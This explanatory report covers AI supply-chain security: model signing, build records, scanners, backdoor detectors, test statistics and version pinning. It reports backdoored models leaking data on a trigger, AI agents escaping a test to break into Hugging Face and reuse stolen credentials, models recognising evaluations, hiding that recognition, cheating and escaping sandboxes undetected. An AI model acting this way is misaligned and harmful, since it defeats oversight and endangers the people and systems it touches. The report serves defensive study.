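A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the chat template. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's template, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore recommends one signature over a list of all the files.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with ordinary signing keys and with Sigstore, a free service for signing software. With Sigstore, the process goes like this:

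1. The publisher's software computes a digest for each file. It can split very large files and process the pieces in parallel.
2. The software puts the file names and digests into one list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, for example, and signs the manifest with a temporary key that Sigstore ties to that account. The publisher has no long-lived key to store or lose.
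4. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.
5. The customer downloads the model and its signature, and tells the checking software whose signature to expect. The software checks the signature and the log entry, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

CoSAI advises customers to run the last step right after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it, because a file can also change on the customer's own disk.

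The check depends on the customer naming the right signer. The account that published the fake Privacy Filter model could have signed it with a valid signature. A customer who checked only that the signature was valid would have accepted the password-stealing program, while one who required OpenAI's signature would have got an error. IBM's *Signature verification* lists the exact email address and login service that customers of its Granite models should check for. IBM publishes these on its own website, so someone who broke into a model hub couldn't change them.

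The log makes a forged signature visible but doesn't prevent it. If a thief takes over a publisher's account and signs a model with it, the entry stays in the log, where the publisher can find it. This helps only if somebody checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, said that an automatic monitor was still in development.

Signing helps less with compressed models. The invoice company's local model might be a GGUF file that a volunteer made from a developer's full-size weights. Compression changes the digests, so the developer's signature no longer matches. A signature from the volunteer would show only that the volunteer published the file. The company could instead check the developer's signature on the full-size weights, compress them itself and sign the result with its own key. A second server could then check the company's signature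 before loading the model.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models that it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Signing at upload is convenient, but it can't reveal a change an insider made between the end of training and the upload. CoSAI recommends signing at both points.

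It is unclear how many customers check signatures, because the checks run on customers' machines, where a hub can't easily count them. NVIDIA shows a "Signed Models" badge in its catalogue, but customers who rely on the badge are trusting the catalogue page and have not checked the files they downloaded.

Signatures are particularly useful for an agent that picks models while it runs, because a rule about signers also covers models that nobody at the company has seen. For example, the company could let the agent load any model signed by one of three named publishers. The agent could then load anything those publishers ever sign, including their experiments and mistakes.

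### Records of how a model was built

A build attestation is a signed statement of which process made a file and from which inputs. Customers need one to learn how the publisher made the files, because a signature on the finished files doesn't show this. A common attestation format called in-toto combines the files' digests with a claim about them. The model-signing software also uses this format, but so far its statements do little more than list the files.

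SLSA, a framework for protecting software builds, defines a provenance record that names the system that ran the build and the build's instructions and inputs. At SLSA's first level, the record exists, but nothing prevents its author from including false information. At the second, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At the third, the service also keeps its signing keys where the build's own steps can't access them.

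That separation matters in cases like the LiteLLM attack, in which a compromised scanner exposed the publishing credentials. If customers had required a third-level record from LiteLLM's usual build service, the attacker could not have gotten the malicious versions accepted with the stolen publishing token alone.

The Sigstore developers have a separate project that produces SLSA records for models built on GitHub's automation service or Google Cloud. GitHub's service is better suited to training a small model or compressing one than to a training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks.

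Customers can check some build records by repeating the build. If the volunteer's record lists the full-size weights, the conversion software and its settings, the invoice company can run the same conversion and compare digests. A match would show that the volunteer added nothing. A mismatch would need investigation, because a different software version can also change the file. Almost nobody could check a large training run this way, because repeating it would cost about as much as the original, and small differences in how chips calculate would usually lead to different weights.

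An accurate build record can also describe a poisoned build. A build attestation for the backdoored models in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments would list the poisoned dataset under its correct digest.

### A bill of materials for the local model

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. The two main formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX, and both can now describe models and datasets. Sigstore's signing tool for software supports both formats, so a publisher can sign the list as well as the product.

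A simplified entry for the invoice agent's local model might look like this, with invented names and shortened digests:

| Field | Entry | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the server | bank-details-model | The company |
| Name on the hub | SomeVolunteer/SmallModel-8B-GGUF | The company's download log |
| Digest of the file | 9f2c…41ab | The company, which computed it |
| Digest of the chat template | 77d0…c3e8 | The company, which computed it |
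| Parent model | ExampleLab/SmallModel-8B | The volunteer |
| Compression | 4-bit, software version not given | The volunteer |
| Training data | Not declared | Nobody |
| Signature | None found | The company |

The last column adds to the usual fields and makes the entry much more useful, because without it the volunteer's unchecked claim about the parent would look as reliable as a digest the company computed itself.

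Many provenance entries would have gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some models name no base model because they were trained from scratch. But every language model has training data, so the low share naming a dataset points to missing information. Publishers fill in these fields themselves, so some entries may also be wrong.

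### What a fixed list misses

A list written in advance describes the local model well because the file stays the same. For the invoice agent's other components, the company could only write "the current version behind this alias", "any model in the gateway's pool" and "whatever code the accounting vendor has deployed". Even if the company listed every model in the pool, the list wouldn't show which one had judged the extra €380 on the contractor's bill.

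A record of each run would fill this gap. For every step, the agent's software could save the time, the model name it requested, the model and provider named in the reply, and the digests of any local files it loaded. If a skill's instructions sent the agent to a web page, the software could save that page too, which would have preserved the evidence in a case like AIR's. Entries in Liu and colleagues' gateway log took up about 1.26 kilobytes each. At that size, a record of the seven steps for one invoice would take up about 9 kilobytes.

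If the company later learned that a model or skill was harmful, it could look up the payments that model or skill had affected instead of rechecking all of them. Parts of the record would still be unverified claims from others, such as the name the gateway returned for the frontier model. The software should store the record where the agent can't edit it, because a hijacked agent with command-line access could otherwise delete the evidence.

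### Testing who the parent is

A customer who has both sets of weights can test a publisher's claim about a model's parent. Further training usually changes weights only a little, so a child model stays much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. Compression is also recognisable, because each weight should differ from the original by no more than the rounding allows. The invoice company could expand its GGUF file and compare it with the developer's weights.

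A close match supports the claim that one model was derived from another, but it doesn't show that the derived model is harmless, since compression alone can activate a hidden backdoor.

If the weights aren't available, a tester can measure how closely a model's answers resemble those of its claimed parent and of, say, 99 unrelated models. If the claimed parent were also unrelated, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest match. If it is the closest match, that is therefore fairly strong evidence of some relationship.

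Finding an unknown parent is much harder than testing a suspected one. With a 1% false alarm rate, a test against 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false parents. A match also doesn't reliably show which model is the parent, because two similar models may both descend from a third. Dated entries in a signing log can help, since a model that existed in March can't descend from one first trained in June.

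The accuracy of audits of remote services gives a rough idea of how reliable comparisons of answers are, although those audits try to identify a model rather than its parent. Text classifiers were only about 80% accurate at telling apart two sizes from the same series, and a parentage test has to separate similarly close relatives. A publisher can also fake the resemblance with extra training, as the Gemma imitation showed.

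*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) is about using fingerprints to fill in missing information about models. This could help with the many empty fields on Hugging Face, but a bill of materials should label information obtained this way as inferred and give the fingerprint test's error rate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They escaped the test environment and looked for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

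In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts). A fuller account followed on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

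In its first statement, Hugging Face said it had "verified clean" its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software), but for models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the later account, explains that the packages and images matched their expected digests. Comparing digests tests the files directly, while a finding of "no evidence" depends on how complete the logs are. Dubach similarly notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had write access, even though no unauthorised software reached customers.

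The accounts differ slightly on what the agents did with that access. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches in its code. OpenAI later reported that the agents modified a private repository, proposed a code change and triggered an automated build, but that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted without a release. Both accounts suggest that customers received no altered software.

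A signature check would catch an intruder who broke into a hub and simply replaced a model's weights, but CoSAI goes too far in arguing that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. The intruder could also delete the signature, so customers have to refuse unsigned copies of models that should be signed. Changing the signer's name on the model's page would fool customers who copied the expected identity from there. An older version with a known flaw would still have a genuine signature, so customers also have to check the version. If the hub signs on behalf of its users, an intruder may be able to sign as well. Many customers load models with Hugging Face's own libraries, and an altered library could skip the check.

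Signatures also protect models when a thief steals a user's credentials instead of breaking into the hub. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access and shared them with other agents. A thief with such a credential could replace a model under its real owner's name, but couldn't sign as the owner without also taking over the account or key the owner signs with.

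The agents got a package cache inside OpenAI's own systems to store their own image under the name of a trusted one, so a machine that asked for the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run the agents' image. A machine that checked it against the trusted image's known digest would have rejected it.

A company that downloaded a signed model during the break-in could have checked the model in minutes, without waiting for Hugging Face's investigation. If the model was unsigned, a company that had kept a copy or digest from before 9 July, when the agents' campaign began, could still have compared the file with that.

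### Three hard cases

Suppose a well-known developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data, then signs it. The signature is valid and the build record is accurate, but the model has a backdoor. Provenance doesn't reveal the backdoor, but it helps once somebody finds it. The digest identifies every identical copy, and build records that list the model as a parent identify its descendants. Customers also know whom to ask about other models trained on the same data.

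The reverse case is a sound model from an anonymous publisher. A missing name isn't evidence of harm, and the company can test the exact file and record its digest. The OpenSSF specification also lets the publisher sign with a key that isn't tied to a name. Customers would then know that version 2 came from whoever made version 1. They still couldn't hold anyone responsible, so the company would have to rely on its own tests and on strict limits on what the model can do.

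A merged model's origin is harder to trace because the model has several parents. People make merges by combining the weights of existing models, for example by averaging them. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists merging among the ways models depend on one another. For a merge of ten models, the signature covers only the result, so a full record also needs the digests of all ten parents, the share each contributed, and each parent's own history. If each parent has an independent 1% chance of being bad, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is. Averaging may weaken a parent's backdoor, but the company can't assume that it does.

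Weight comparisons can recover some of this history. Suppose ten models descend from the same base model, and training moved each one's weights by the same distance in unrelated directions. If someone averages the ten, the similarity between the merge's total change and any one parent's change is

1/√10 ≈ 0.32

on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A model that wasn't in the merge would score about 0, so a tester could pick out the ten parents. But the tester needs the weights of every candidate, and a private or deleted parent would leave a gap that no comparison could fill.

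## Vetting a model before it is admitted

Vetting ends in a decision to admit a component for stated uses. It does not certify that the component is safe. For the invoice company's local model, the decision might read: "The file with this digest, run with our own chat template, may read pages with bank details and return an account number. It may not call tools." The same file might not be acceptable in an agent with more authority. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

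| Layer of vetting | What the company needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scanning | The model file | Code that runs on loading | Instructions in the template, backdoors in the weights |
| Template inspection | The chat template | Added instructions | Backdoors in the weights |
| Capability tests | Access to the model | Work the model can't do | Harm that leaves the work intact |
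| Tests with planted instructions | The model inside the agent | A model that is easy to hijack | Attacks unlike those in the tests |
| Backdoor search | Usually the weights, often the base model's too | Some hidden triggers | Triggers of an unfamiliar kind |

For a hosted model, the company has to rely almost entirely on tests of behaviour.

### What file scanners catch

A company that refuses pickle files needs file scanners much less, but refusing them isn't always practical. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found that 9.3% still used pickle, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

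Most scanners check the functions that a model file calls against a list. ModelScan flags functions on a list of dangerous ones, Fickling flags anything missing from a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods. But harmless models use some of the same functions as malware. All three scanners flagged YOLO11, a popular object-detection model, because it looks up one of its own parts with a function that attackers also use.

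Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions step by step without carrying out the risky ones. A language model then judges whether those steps do anything besides rebuild the model. The researchers compared the four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
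| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read, which overstates the performance of the three older ones. None of those three could read a group of malicious files whose packaging hid the code from scanners but not from the software that loads models. DITTO's result depends on which language model it uses to judge the files. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. A company that uses such a scanner therefore has to choose and test the scanner's model as well.

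Another approach is to load the file on an isolated machine and watch what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that one such tool, ModelShield, raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that ModelTracer, an older tool of this type, missed 40 of the 84. ModelScan missed nine and PickleScan five, though each flagged 16 harmless files. Watching a file load reveals only what it does that time. For example, two of the files ModelShield missed referred to another file that wasn't there.

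A model hub's labels can pass malicious files and flag harmless ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. Hugging Face had also labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe" in the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, but the researchers classed all 21 as harmless. A company should record which scanner read a file and whether the scan finished, and treat an unscanned file as one that has not passed.

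### Reading the templates

Inspecting chat templates takes less work because so many models share the same text. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson narrowed about 156,000 GGUF models down to roughly 50 templates worth reading and found none that was malicious. The main check compares the template on the model's web page with the one inside the file, which is the one the software applies. Most mismatches had an innocent explanation, such as an edit for different software.

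The result dates from January 2026, ten months before Malspark's scan found altered templates in circulation. Hodgkinson's program also downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file. That was enough to read the template, but it would have missed a program attached after the weights, such as Mir2k's trojan.

### Testing how the model behaves

Capability tests check whether a model can do the job. The invoice company could test a model on past invoices for which it knows the right answers, and would quickly notice a broken conversion or a model that misreads totals.

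However, good task performance is weak evidence that a model is secure. In one experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, a model completed 23% of a set of online-shop service tasks before extra training and 44% afterwards. But the attack had poisoned 5% of the training records, and the improved model leaked customer data every time the trigger appeared. A company that compared the two versions only by task completion would have picked the one with the backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers trained a poisoned model further, rewarding it only for completing tasks. Its success rate rose by about ten percentage points, but it still leaked data in more than 99% of triggered tasks.

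A company can test resistance to planted instructions by hiding some in the documents its agent reads and counting how often the agent obeys them. The attacks should adapt to the agent, as Chen and colleagues' did, and some should be designed to cause plausible errors, such as a changed account number.

These tests can still miss a weakness that an attacker has trained into the model. Boisvert and colleagues found that a model obeyed one planted instruction 17% of the time before the poisoned training and 100% of the time after it. A company whose tests used other instructions might not notice the difference.

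### What 300 clean tests prove

If a model's failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all 300 of 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^300, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A company that sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures.

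Under a 1% failure limit, an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month could still fail on ten of them. The tests also have to be independent, since 300 rewordings of one invoice provide evidence closer to that of one test than of 300. Requiring a perfect score can also reject a reliable model, because one that fails only once in 1,000 cases would fail at least one of the 300 tests 26% of the time.

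The 1% limit holds only for inputs like those in the tests. For example, a backdoor might respond only to one particular 12-character invoice reference. Testing even 300,000 ordinary invoices would not reveal it, because none of them would contain that reference, but an attacker could trigger it by sending a single invoice that did.

Testing combinations multiplies the number of runs. Five models and 40 plugins form 200 pairs, so running 300 tests on each pair takes 60,000 runs. At an assumed 10 cents and two minutes per run, those would cost $6,000 and take 2,000 hours of running time, though many can run in parallel. But the 95% confidence applies to each pair separately. If every pair failed 1% of the time, about ten of the 200 would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident about all 200 together, a company would need roughly 826 tests per pair, or about 165,000 runs.

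The safest pairs to skip are those that can't occur. If the agent's settings limit each plugin to two of the five models, 80 pairs remain and the number of runs falls from 60,000 to 24,000. This assumes that the software always enforces the limit, even when a model is down and a substitute takes over. A command that the agent program runs without calling the model needs only one set of tests, whichever models the company uses.

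Other shortcuts rest on weaker assumptions:

- A company could test each plugin only with its weakest model and assume that the others do at least as well. But Gong and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no single weakest model.
- It could skip plugins that only read information. This assumes that nothing else in the same task can send the information out.
- It could spread 300 runs at random over all 200 pairs. That limits the average failure rate, but a pair that fails every time has a 22% chance of never coming up. An attacker who can steer the agent's choices could then send work to exactly that pair.

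### Searching for a hidden trigger

Because ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, some researchers look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. Watch the Weights, a detector from 2025, compares a model's weights with those of its base model and finds the main directions in which training changed them. It then flags internal activity that lines up unusually with those directions while the model performs a task. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a score from the weight changes and flags a model that scores higher than known clean ones. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of the changes and reports anything suspicious.

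*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the model's weights. It repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as input, in the hope that the model will produce the trigger for any backdoor it has.

| Method | Measured on | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | Agents doing tasks from two benchmarks | All attacks | 97% and 100% of harmless tasks |
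| Score from weight changes | Fine-tuned models | 50 of 50 | 2 of 6 clean models, 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Language model reading a summary | Fine-tuned updates to a model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 clean updates |
| Feeding answers back | Six language models | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models |

Only the figures that Boisvert and colleagues report for Watch the Weights describe agents at work, and they are the least encouraging. The alarm sounded on nearly every harmless task, which makes it useless. The researchers attribute this to the examples of normal activity used to set the alarm, which differed from the agent's actual tasks. To avoid the problem, a company would need a clean sample of its own agent's work, and that sample would go out of date if the agent's tasks kept changing.

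The language model that read summaries did much better, but it was tested on only one type of backdoor, which replaced one web address with another. If one update in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the measured rates would give about 26 false alarms for each backdoor found. When the language model's instructions described the replacement as intended, it flagged only one of the 47 backdoored updates. A company therefore shouldn't copy a publisher's description of a model into the reviewing model's instructions, because an attacker could use the description to present a backdoor as intended.

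The score from weight changes at first flagged two clean models because they had been trained at a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. A correction removed both false alarms. But with only six clean models, finding no false alarms is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%, by the same calculation as for the 300 tests. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rated clean models "suspicious", and its developers, who began with only three backdoored and five clean models, say that their checks can't establish error rates.

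Feeding answers back has a low false alarm rate per round, but a search takes many rounds. If each round independently had a 2.16% chance of finding a trigger, it would take about 138 rounds to find one with 95% probability. Over that many rounds, a clean model would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The 2.16% is an average across six models, and the rate varies widely between them, with Qwen-3 the highest at 7.0%.

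Chu found no benchmark for threats that wait for a trigger in the 116 surveyed papers, although the survey also mentions BackdoorLLM, which covers eight kinds of backdoor in language models. The missing benchmarks are therefore probably ones that test agents. For now, a model that sets off one of these detectors is worth investigating, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is safe.

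### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in the two. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure does not show whether this suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

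Evidence is mixed on how testing affects a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved or worsened its results substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

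A small experiment from November suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The result may be compatible with the finding above, because the added line revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence.

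Using its own measure, based on the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether those choices became better or worse, so customers can't correct for the effect.

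Reading a model's answers for signs that it suspects a test isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's December report, found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. For example, according to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models.

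Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape, it succeeded without an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

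The invoice company can make its tests harder to recognize by using real past invoices, ordinary file names and instructions that don't hint at what the company is checking. It can also compare how often the agent skips a required check in tests and in daily use. A large gap would mean that the tests are a poor guide to daily use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists monitoring in actual use alongside tests and adversarial audits.

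A model's failure in a test is informative even if the model thought the situation was artificial. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence. A pass deserves less weight, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass every test it recognised.

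### Whether vetting can keep up

New models arrive faster than most companies can test them. If a router's pool has 43 models and there are 40 plugins, 300 tests per pair would take 516,000 runs, and the pool might change before the company finished. Waiting is also risky, since a newer model may resist attacks better than the one it would replace.

The depth of testing can depend on what a model is allowed to do. A model that drafts polite reminders to suppliers might need only file checks and 30 tests without a failure, which would suggest that it fails no more than about 10% of the time. A model that assesses disputed bills might need 300 such tests, and one whose output can change a payment might need 3,000, plus an independent check on every payment. This approach saves a lot of work, but it fails if text from a lightly tested model reaches a more sensitive step. If the model that writes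 reminders also summarises disputes for the model that assesses them, both should be tested equally thoroughly.

Companies could also share test results. Tests of an open-weight model apply to every copy with the same digest, and they can be fairly thorough if 100 companies split the cost. Shared results are less useful for hosted models, because the provider can change the version or settings, and shared tests can't cover each company's own plugins. If a shared test misses something, all 100 companies may admit the same bad model. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them, so each company should keep some of its own tests private.

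A third option is to use an unvetted model with very limited permissions. The invoice company could give a new model copies of real disputed bills, with no tools, and compare its answers with the approved model's without acting on the new model's answers. Because the bills are real work, there is little to indicate to the model that it is being tested. At ten disputed bills a week, however, collecting 300 cases would take 30 weeks. The new model's provider would also see the bills, so the company should leave out anything confidential or run the model on its own server.

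Tiers, shared tests and limits on permissions make vetting practical for two or three models, but not for every model in a large and changing pool. Tiers and shared tests help a company find only the failures that its tests can trigger. Limits on permissions also restrict the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found, so the company should keep them in place after a model has passed.

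## Pinning the versions that may run

A signature or a test result loses most of its value if the agent later runs another version of the component. Pinning is meant to prevent this by fixing the exact version that may run and refusing any other. Listing a version number in a settings file isn't enough, because something also has to reject versions that don't match. Before pinning a model, a company has to decide what counts as the same model.

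### What counts as the same model

People usually identify a model with its weights, but the same weights can give different answers when something around them changes.

| Part | What it does | Can a company fix it in a downloaded model? | In a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Yes, by digest | No |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers for the model, and its output back into text | Yes, by digest | No |
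| Chat template | Arranges the conversation and can add text to it | Yes, and the company can supply its own | No |
| Custom code | Runs some unusual designs | Yes, by digest, though refusing it is safer | No |
| Quantization | Compresses the weights | Yes, by keeping one compressed file | Only if the provider offers a choice, and then on trust |
| Sampling settings | Control randomness and length | Yes | Only the ones the provider exposes |
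| Provider-side instructions | Add text that the customer doesn't see | Not applicable | No |

A digest of the weights alone doesn't cover the tokenizer, which contains a table that matches pieces of text with numbers. If someone swapped the entries for "approve" and "reject", the model's verdicts would come out reversed even though the weights hadn't changed. One digest covers a whole GGUF file, including the tokenizer and template, but a safetensors model usually needs one for each of its files or one for the whole list.

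Sampling settings belong in the pin even when the company is happy with the defaults, because a software update can change them. Fixing everything in the table still doesn't guarantee identical text, as Cai and colleagues showed in a test with the randomness turned off.

Under a looser definition, two models are the same if they behave alike in tests. This is enough for deciding whether a replacement does the job, but not for security, because a model with a backdoor behaves like the original until the trigger appears. A company that has the files should therefore require identical files. With a hosted model, it can only test whether the behaviour is the same.

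### Names, aliases, dates, commits and digests

Settings files refer to models and plugins in several ways, and with some of them an agent can end up running a new version even though the settings haven't changed.

| Reference | Example | Who can change what it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Name on a hub | SomeVolunteer/SmallModel-8B-GGUF | The account's owner, or whoever registers the name later |
| Alias | opus | The provider |
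| Version tag | v1.0.0 | The repository's owner, who can move the tag |
| Dated version | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | The provider, although the date implies that it won't |
| Commit | A 40-character identifier | Nobody, if the software checks what it received |
| Digest | 9f2c…41ab | Nobody, if the software checks what it received |

A name's form doesn't reliably show whether what it refers to can change. Microsoft keeps adding models to its router version "2025-11-18", even though the name includes a date. The name "claude-opus-4-5" has no date, but according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* it refers to the same model as the dated name in the table.

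A commit is a snapshot of a repository. Git, the software that most repositories use to track changes, computes each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so any change produces a new identifier. In GitHub's system for Copilot plugins, a catalogue entry can point to a full commit or to a tag such as "v1.0.0", which can later be moved to a different commit. GitHub's documentation describes installs from a commit as immune to moved tags and rewritten history.

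Pinning a plugin does not fix the responses of a remote server it uses, because a commit or digest covers only the files it was computed from. Red Hat (2026) points out in its advice on Claude Code plugins that a plugin can contain the address of a remote tool server, and that the server's owner can change what it returns without a commit or a review.

### Why a hosted model comes with only a promise

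A company can compute a digest only from a file it has, so it couldn't check a digest published by the provider of a hosted model. The provider could change the model and leave the old digest in place. Hardware attestation would solve this, but few customers can get it. Audits of a service's answers can reveal some changes but can't prove that nothing has changed.

A model's behaviour can also change unintentionally while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs at Anthropic in August 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4. At their worst, routing errors affected 16% of requests, and another bug put stray characters into answers. Naming the exact version did not protect customers, because the faults were in the systems that served the model.

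Their other example is less convincing because the study they cite compared two versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March and June 2023. The share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between them. Chishti and colleagues describe this as a change without a new version, but a customer who named the March version would have avoided the drop, so the example supports using dated names.

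A dated name is still useful because it rules out planned changes. But the customer can't enforce it, so they should treat it as a term of the contract rather than a technical control.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that made pins unreliable for plugins that come as files in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, even though such plugins should be easier to pin.

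These agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each plugin. A careful marketplace operator reviews a plugin at one commit and records that commit in the catalogue, so that later changes to the repository don't reach users. The agents requested the right commit but didn't check that they had received it. A Git branch, which is a separate line of work in a repository, can have almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit's identifier. When a repository contained both, Git could deliver the branch instead of the commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a branch with a different misleading name could then take its place.

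The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, for example as its author or through a maintainer's stolen account, but did not need to control the marketplace. The agent installed the attacker's code and reported a normal installation at the pinned commit.

Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on the user's machine without the user doing anything.

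AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. By late September, they had responded as follows.

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

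The fix is small. According to The Next Web, the agent only has to check which commit it has on disk and stop if that differs from the pin. OpenAI's public changelog mentions such a check. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but not this one, so an administrator who used them to judge the update's urgency would have seen no reason to hurry. As of 18 September, no vendor had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A tool that finds outdated software by checking that catalogue would have missed it.

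AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says in its announcement that customers who used them were not affected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept after the postmark-mcp update of 2025 and the LiteLLM attack in March. OpenAI published a fix and Anthropic confirmed one to AIR, so the flaw itself is not in doubt. But AIR's figure of millions of affected agents is based on how many people use these products, not how many an attacker reached.

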